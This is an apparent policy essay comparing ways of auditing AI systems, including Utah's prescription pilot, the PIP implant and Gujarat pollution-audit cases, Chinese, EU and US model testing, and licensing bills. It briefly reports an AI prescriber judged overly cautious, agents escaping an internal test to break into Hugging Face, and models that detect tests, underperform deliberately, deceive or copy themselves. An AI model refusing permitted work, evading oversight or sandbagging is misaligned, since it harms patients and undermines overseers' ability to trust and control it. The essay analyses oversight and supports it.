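In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has been renewing prescriptions for about 190 drugs since January 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. When the AI recommended a renewal, the reviewing physician agreed 91% of the time, or 97% if a second physician's approval also counted as agreement. Doctronic would therefore meet a 95% requirement like Nolla's only if the second physician's approval counted. Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state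 has started an independent review.

Physicians considered the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. That might help patients, but the earlier agreement figures would be weaker evidence about the adjusted system.

Originally, Doctronic could leave the first stage after 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one per drug. The office later changed this to 250 for each group of drugs and removed two drugs from the list. Progress has been slow, with the AI completing fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to state data reported by the Utah radio station KUER and cited in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

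Physicians objected to the Doctronic pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern. The board wanted the pilot suspended and said it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The office has since set up a working group with the board that reviews new proposals before approval.

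Federal oversight is also light. State and federal law don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to step in, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not suggest that the state endorses its product or use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name.

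Dai, the researcher who studied recalls, wants something similar for devices in general, with either proper human studies before launch or approvals that expire unless the evidence shows that the product works, according to a news release from his university quoted by Optometry Times (2025). Utah's agreements do expire, but the stages described above include no comparison group, and matching physicians' decisions shows only that the AI prescribes much as they do. To find out whether patients' skin improves as much as it would under a dermatologist's care, Utah would have to randomly assign some of them to a dermatologist, as the Swedish trial did with its two ways of reading mammograms.

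## Assessors paid by the firms they assess

A provider that needs an outside assessment under the AI Act usually chooses its notified body and pays the fee. New York employers also hire their own bias auditors. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the EU for leaving this work to private bodies under contract to the providers. An assessor that fails too many clients may lose business to one that passes more. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from two cases outside AI, a fraud that a notified body overlooked for years and an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting factories.

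### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Its notified body, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, assessed its quality management system. The certified implants contained an approved gel, but from late 2002 PIP fraudulently used an industrial silicone gel instead.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. According to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), PIP hid its own gel during the annual audits.

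The fraud came out in 2010 after an inspection by the French medicines agency, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The newspaper reported that about 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had the implants, and that the agency recorded more than 7,500 ruptures. The French health ministry advised the women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

The appeal court in Aix thought a fairly simple check would have revealed a problem. PIP had only one authorised supplier of gel. If the auditors had compared PIP's purchases from that supplier with the number of implants it made, they would have seen an obvious mismatch over several years. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel.

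A notified body could make the same mistake with face recognition software by certifying one version while the provider sells another. The logs that the AI Act requires would be the equivalent of PIP's purchase records and could show which version customers run.

### The duty to inspect

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. PIP was insolvent. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that certification was not meant to protect patients, and that announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required.

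In its 2017 ruling in case C-219/15, the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps needed to find out whether it still qualified for its certificate. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left national law to determine whether patients could claim damages from a careless one.

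This left a gap, because an auditor who never looks at the purchase records will miss any evidence in them. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had missed warning signs. A court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, the appeal court in Aix cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021, the Aix court ruled the other way in a related case, accepting claims from 13,456 women and upholding provisional payments of €3,000 each, or about €40 million in total.

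The highest court, the Cour de cassation (2023), then said the auditors should have noticed from the records they checked that PIP was buying too little approved gel. They had also found serious, repeated problems with sterilisation and complaint handling. Together, these signs justified an unannounced visit. The auditors worked for TÜV Rheinland's French sister company, which had played down the problems, recommended keeping the certificate and grown steadily closer to PIP. In another ruling that day, the Cour de cassation noted an appeal court's finding that auditors should have spotted the discrepancies in November 2004, more than five years before the scandal broke.

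TÜV Rheinland's lawyer had argued that an earlier judgment against the company contradicted both the EU ruling and a Versailles appeal court decision. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports two more French rulings from 2024 that the certifier could be liable for failing to carry out unannounced inspections.

The findings about the French auditors are consistent with the worry about paid assessors, but they don't prove that the fee was to blame. PIP worked hard to deceive visiting inspectors, and the public medicines agency also didn't discover the fraud until 2010.

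The scandal changed how notified bodies inspect device makers. In 2013, the European Commission recommended unannounced visits, and the device law adopted in 2017 requires at least one every five years, with tests on a sample of products. But TÜV-Verband, the trade association of German testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the Commission's planned reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. It warned again of fewer independent checks when the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. Its members sell these inspections, but the PIP case supports its argument.

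The AI Act requires periodic audits by notified bodies but does not require any to be unannounced. For software, a surprise test may be more useful than a surprise visit to an office. The notified body could obtain the product through an ordinary customer and test that copy, much as the US road safety agency buys the cars it tests from dealers.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In 1996, a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits, and the factories hired and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system with strict rules on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could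 lose their certification.

Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 factories into two groups for 2009 and 2010. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

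1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the audit found.
3. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically within a couple of weeks of the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

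Towards the end, the colleges also re-checked factories under the old system, so the researchers could compare how honest auditors were in the two groups. The table is calculated from their estimates for all pollutants.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 61% |
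| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors had favoured figures that would not attract attention. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the re-checks fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary between factories) about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction. Water pollution fell clearly, but the small drop in air pollution could be due to chance.

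The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. These factories also had the most reason to fear punishment, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Part of the average reduction also comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

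### Which part of the reform worked

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed group. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme. Extra income for better equipment can't explain it either, since the firms could have used that equipment at every factory they audited.

The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got all four. The bonus started a year later than the rest, and reported pollution in the reformed group then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest. But the bonus was not randomly assigned, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is weaker evidence that re-checks helped on their own. Under the old system, auditors reported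 more accurately after a recent re-check at one of their factories.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and make up the readings, or accept a bribe. With re-checks but no random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still attract customers.

Gujarat nevertheless adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and factories have paid a fixed fee. But as of 2019, officials were still reviewing the auditors' reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The experiment did not test the scheme without repeat measurements. Regulators in two other Indian states considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

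### Applying the reform to AI audits

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's managers and assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body must not offer consultancy that conflicts with its independence. It must have procedures to protect its impartiality, and it remains fully responsible for any work it subcontracts.

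These rules are sensible, but the provider is still the customer. TÜV Rheinland was a separate company from PIP, and Gujarat's auditors also worked under formal safeguards. The Act makes it harder for a provider to shop around after being refused a certificate, because the notified body that refused it must inform the others, but the provider can still choose a lenient body first.

Random assignment would deal with that, though it would be harder to organise than in Gujarat. The experiment there drew on 34 to 42 audit firms, all certified to do the same job. If only two notified bodies in Europe can assess emotion recognition, a random draw between them won't achieve much. Assessors also need time to understand a complex system, and for such cases Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. The EU has taken a small step in this direction by having the Commission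 delegate some assessments of the largest companies' systems.

Re-checks may be easier to introduce. If a regulator re-checks a random fifth of all assessments, an assessor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. This would work well for face recognition, where a second laboratory can repeat the test, but less well for the CV tool unless the regulator first sets a fixed test. Without one, two honest assessors could disagree about whether the tool's accuracy is "appropriate", so a bonus for agreeing with the re-check might only reward guessing what the other assessor would think.

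The authority also needs to act on the results. Gujarat's factories cut their pollution where they expected severe penalties, and a provider would have much less reason to improve its software after an honest report if the authority never fined anyone.

### The case for private assessors

Governments have practical reasons to use private assessors. Gujarat's regulator was short of staff and responsible for about 20,000 factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write in *Making environmental audits honest* that regulators often lack the resources to keep up with a fast-growing industry. AI is growing quickly too, and private assessors can hire specialists without waiting for a government budget. They can also serve providers in many countries, so each country doesn't need its own experts on every kind of system.

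Public inspectors can also do poor work. New York's enforcement agency, for example, missed most of the potential violations that the state Comptroller's staff found in published bias audits.

These are good arguments for private assessors, but not for letting providers choose them. Gujarat's factories still pay for their audits even though software picks the auditor. The EU could similarly collect a fixed fee from each provider and pay the notified body itself. Duflo and colleagues estimated that their reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of about $7,300, although they call these figures far from definitive.

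### Accreditation, incident reports and outside researchers

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveys people who audit algorithms or do closely related work. It recommends mandatory independent audits, publication of the main findings, standard ways to report harm, and formal evaluation of the auditors, possibly with accreditation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable.

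Accreditation would exclude incompetent auditors but would not remove the temptation to please a client. Gujarat, for example, had certified all of its auditors. A public database of incidents could do more, especially combined with the PIP ruling. If courts interpret the AI Act the same way, a notified body would have to act on evidence that a certified system may not comply. Repeated public reports that a face recognition system misidentifies Black women would be hard to ignore. The Act already requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the provider has to recognise the incident first.

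Researchers the provider doesn't pay could also find faults, but they have little protection. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) cite their own finding that restrictions on automated access at X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta prevent outsiders from checking what transparency rules assume they can check. The EU's whistleblower law protects people who learn of a breach through their work, so it would cover an engineer at the CV firm but usually not a researcher who tests the tool from outside. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules, as many software companies do for people who report security flaws.

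Burnat and Davidson use a mathematical model to study how such measures might affect a vendor's behaviour. The vendor decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and its customers decide how closely to monitor the product. In their example, the chance of harm is 60% if the vendor does nothing. When customers can't easily switch to another vendor and there are no independent audits, the vendor reduces it to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audit rights lowers it to zero.

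The numbers are invented, so only the direction of the effects is informative. The model also assumes that independent audits produce evidence the vendor can't suppress. An auditor who reports whatever the client wants, as many did in Gujarat, would add much less.

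## Tests of general-purpose models before release

The firm with the CV tool can state what its product is for, and an assessor can test it on that task. The language model inside the tool has no single purpose and may also write computer code, answer medical questions or help a criminal plan a cyberattack. Nobody can test every use, so each government focuses on the dangers that worry it most. Chinese officials look mainly at what a model writes. American and British officials look for abilities that could help someone attack computer networks or build a weapon. The EU leaves most of the testing to developers and can check their work.

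### China's question banks

Since August 2023, a company has had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, set out the detailed method in *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024). The company writes three banks of test questions, draws a random sample from each and counts the acceptable responses.

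| Test | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The first question bank covers 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", which include calls to overthrow the political system, terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The rest include breaches of privacy, theft of business secrets and unreliable answers in services such as medical advice. The bank of questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

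The company can run the tests itself or hire someone else to run them. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, where officials also test the model with questions before they accept the filing. The regulator can therefore keep a chatbot off the market, whereas no EU authority can block the CV tool before it reaches the market.

These are real pass marks, like the limit on the head injury criterion. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model whose answers are acceptable only 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of reaching 90%. But the marks are averages, so a model can pass while failing badly on one subject. The bank of 500 questions that a model should refuse needs only 20 on each of 17 risks. If it has only 20 on terrorism, a random sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. Since the model may answer up to 15 of the 300, it could answer every question on terrorism and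 still pass, unless the officials' own questions exposed the problem.

The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard, replaced the committee's 2024 document in November 2025. It keeps the question banks and the main pass marks. The 2024 document also advised companies to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for misuse in making malware or biological weapons. It set no pass mark for any of these dangers, which are the ones that most concern American and British testers.

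### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are separate from the high-risk procedure that applies to the CV tool. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess whether a model could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale, and whether people could lose control of it.

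The code also asks for tests by qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can skip them if the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through a full assessment. It can also skip them if it looked early enough and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company itself decides whether an exception applies and whether to release the model.

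Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to models. Companies that don't comply face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the enforcement team has few people for this work. The Commission can also have a model taken off the market, but a developer doesn't need its approval to release one.

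The Commission started in November by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Uuk also summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to verify such claims, including those about evaluation results. Thirty-six people could probably check a few important claims for each leading model, but not repeat all of a developer's tests.

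### Voluntary tests in the United States and Britain

In both countries, government institutes test models under agreements with the developers. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to a personal blog, stephenvantran (2026), developers give CAISI versions of their models without the usual safeguards, so that testers can see what the models can do. The Chinese test instead measures how well the safeguards work in the finished service.

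In December 2024, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. In one part of the test, o1 solved 45% of 40 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 35% for the best earlier model they tried. The comparison showed that o1 was better at hacking, but nobody had set a limit for judging whether 45% was too dangerous. Neither institute had the power to stop the release.

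In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added a second kind of review in the US. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that security agencies build a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If a model exceeds the threshold, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

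The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside can catch a mistake. It suggests that independent assessments be done by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Keeping the questions secret makes sense because a developer could otherwise train its model on them, but it also means that a developer can't repeat a test its model fails, as a carmaker can with a crash test.

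This review may not be entirely voluntary. In *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, Hess (2026) listed how voluntary it was among the open questions in July, along with what counted as a frontier model. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, developers may find it hard to refuse a request for review, even though they have no legal duty to accept it.

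The White House has also asked for private audits. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the commitment's force fairly accurately. The companies will choose their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories once did. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, and must meet further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews.

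### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on the most capable models. None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Who would test | Who could block a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government, though without binding federal safety standards |
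| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, whose approval every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the bills, in July with four co-sponsors. In that version, which Trahan's office describes in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the regulator would license the verification organisations, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would also have overridden new state laws on audits and incident reporting for these models. Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in force, but Obernolte has not formally backed it.

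The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to a licensing system because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published an outline in November. Celeste Maloy, the Republican, argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and evaluators would test them both before the developer used them internally and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

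The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Tests will always miss some problems, and a company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to look for them more thoroughly than the examiner does.

At least one developer, Anthropic, has circulated its own bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a leaked draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today.

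### Grading the audit

Companies could also accept deeper audits without waiting for a law. AVERI, a research institute that promotes outside audits of AI developers, proposes four "AI assurance levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems in limited time and depend heavily on information from the company. At higher levels, they get more access, spend longer and look at the whole organisation. At the highest, they would monitor the company continuously and could detect deliberate deception. AVERI recommends the lowest level for frontier model developers in general and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

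Unlike a crash-test star rating, a level describes how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the product is. The levels would still help an insurer or a large customer, who could otherwise mistake six days of restricted interviews for a full investigation. But a company that didn't like the findings could release its model anyway.

### The argument for approval before release

Supporters of licensing want a law that prevents this. They often compare AI with medicines, which a company can't sell in the US until the FDA has reviewed evidence that they are safe and effective. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, used the comparison in May 2026, a month before the administration chose its voluntary review. OpenAI had itself called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recalls. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes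 that CAISI or licensed private auditors should hold back models with unacceptably high risks. The argument has five premises:

1. A powerful model could do so much harm that punishing the developer afterwards would not be enough.
2. Examiners can tell before release whether a model is safe enough.
3. Their finding will remain valid while people use the model.
4. The danger begins with the release, so that is early enough to check.
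5. The protection is worth the cost and delay.

The premise about severe harm depends partly on forecasts, since nobody has yet used a general-purpose model to cause a catastrophe. But it holds even if a catastrophe is unlikely, because a developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and a company that causes a disaster may not be able to pay for the damage. PIP, the maker of the faulty breast implants, was insolvent when its victims sued. Liability is still a useful addition to a licence, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as the way to give a developer's other duties real consequences.

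### Whether examiners can measure safety

The FDA approves a drug for a particular illness, so it can compare patients who took the drug with those who didn't and weigh the benefits against the side effects. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so it is unclear which benefits and harms to count. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, notes that regulators sort nuclear facilities into hazard categories with set safeguards for each, while there is no agreed way to identify when an AI model becomes dangerous.

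This is the strongest objection to licensing, but it applies more to overall safety than to specific dangers. In 2025, Anthropic ran something like a drug trial on its model Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with access to the model without its safeguards scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Each figure had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. A regulator could require every developer to run the same trial.

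Someone would still have to decide how large a difference was acceptable. Anthropic made that decision itself, and released the model with stronger protections because it could not rule out a serious risk. A regulator could set a limit in advance, as other regulators did for chest compression in car crashes, and would have to defend it with about as much evidence. The policy proposal calls for government agencies to publish hazard levels for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control within six months. A first version would probably be crude, but it would at least hold every company to the same standard.

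Good results would be harder to interpret than bad ones, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Basing a licence on what the model can do with its safeguards removed, rather than on how it behaves, reduces this problem, though a model could also deliberately underperform.

### How long an approval would last

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer may update its model every few weeks. Users can also give an unchanged model new tools that let it do things the examiners never saw. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them.

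The speed of review therefore matters. Suppose five developers each finish a new model every two months, for a total of 30 models a year. If each review takes 30 days, the regulator will have two or three models under review at any time. If each takes ten months, which is typical for a new drug, the regulator will have 25 under review, and a developer will have finished five newer models by the time it gets an answer. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a requirement for approval would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

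It also questions whether private assessors are the best way to add capacity. That profession would have to start almost from nothing, and with only about five leading developers, the government might be able to test models faster and more independently itself. The regulator could save time by authorising some changes in advance, as the FDA does for AI in medical devices. Approvals could also expire, so that widely used models would have to undergo newer tests.

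### Use inside the company

A check at release comes too late if the model is already dangerous while the developer is using it internally. Developers use new models to write code and run experiments, sometimes with access to important systems, well before customers see them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from an internal test, and rules that apply only to releases would not have covered that test.

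In a September letter to the Senate, the campaign group ARI (2026) and dozens of other organisations asked for more examination of models before both internal and external use. The SAFE AI Act would require this. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required large developers only to report catastrophic risks from internal use.

A company can't give a new drug to its first human volunteers until it has sent the FDA its laboratory results and waited 30 days. AI has no equally clear starting point for review, because engineers try out a model many times while they are still training it, and a law that treated each trial as a deployment would stop the work. Examiners based inside the company could agree on sensible points for a review, such as before a model first gets access to the internet or to the company's own code, but they might grow too close to the staff they supervise.

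### What approval would cost

Approval is expensive. In fiscal year 2025, the FDA charged about $4.3 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, and the trials cost far more. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford a comparable fee, but a small company can't. Licensing could therefore protect the largest developers from competition, which is one reason to be wary when they ask for it.

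Legislators can limit this by exempting smaller companies. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, every developer of frontier models would have published a report on each model's capabilities and risks, but only the very largest would have needed independent verification. The FDA similarly waives its fee for a small company's first application.

But a firm's size is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its model is. A small firm can download a capable model, remove its safeguards and release the result for very little money. If the law exempts that firm, the most dangerous version of the model may go unexamined, but an examination may cost more than the firm's budget. The regulator could deal with part of the problem by examining the original model as if someone had already removed the safeguards, and by charging the developer that trained it for the examination.
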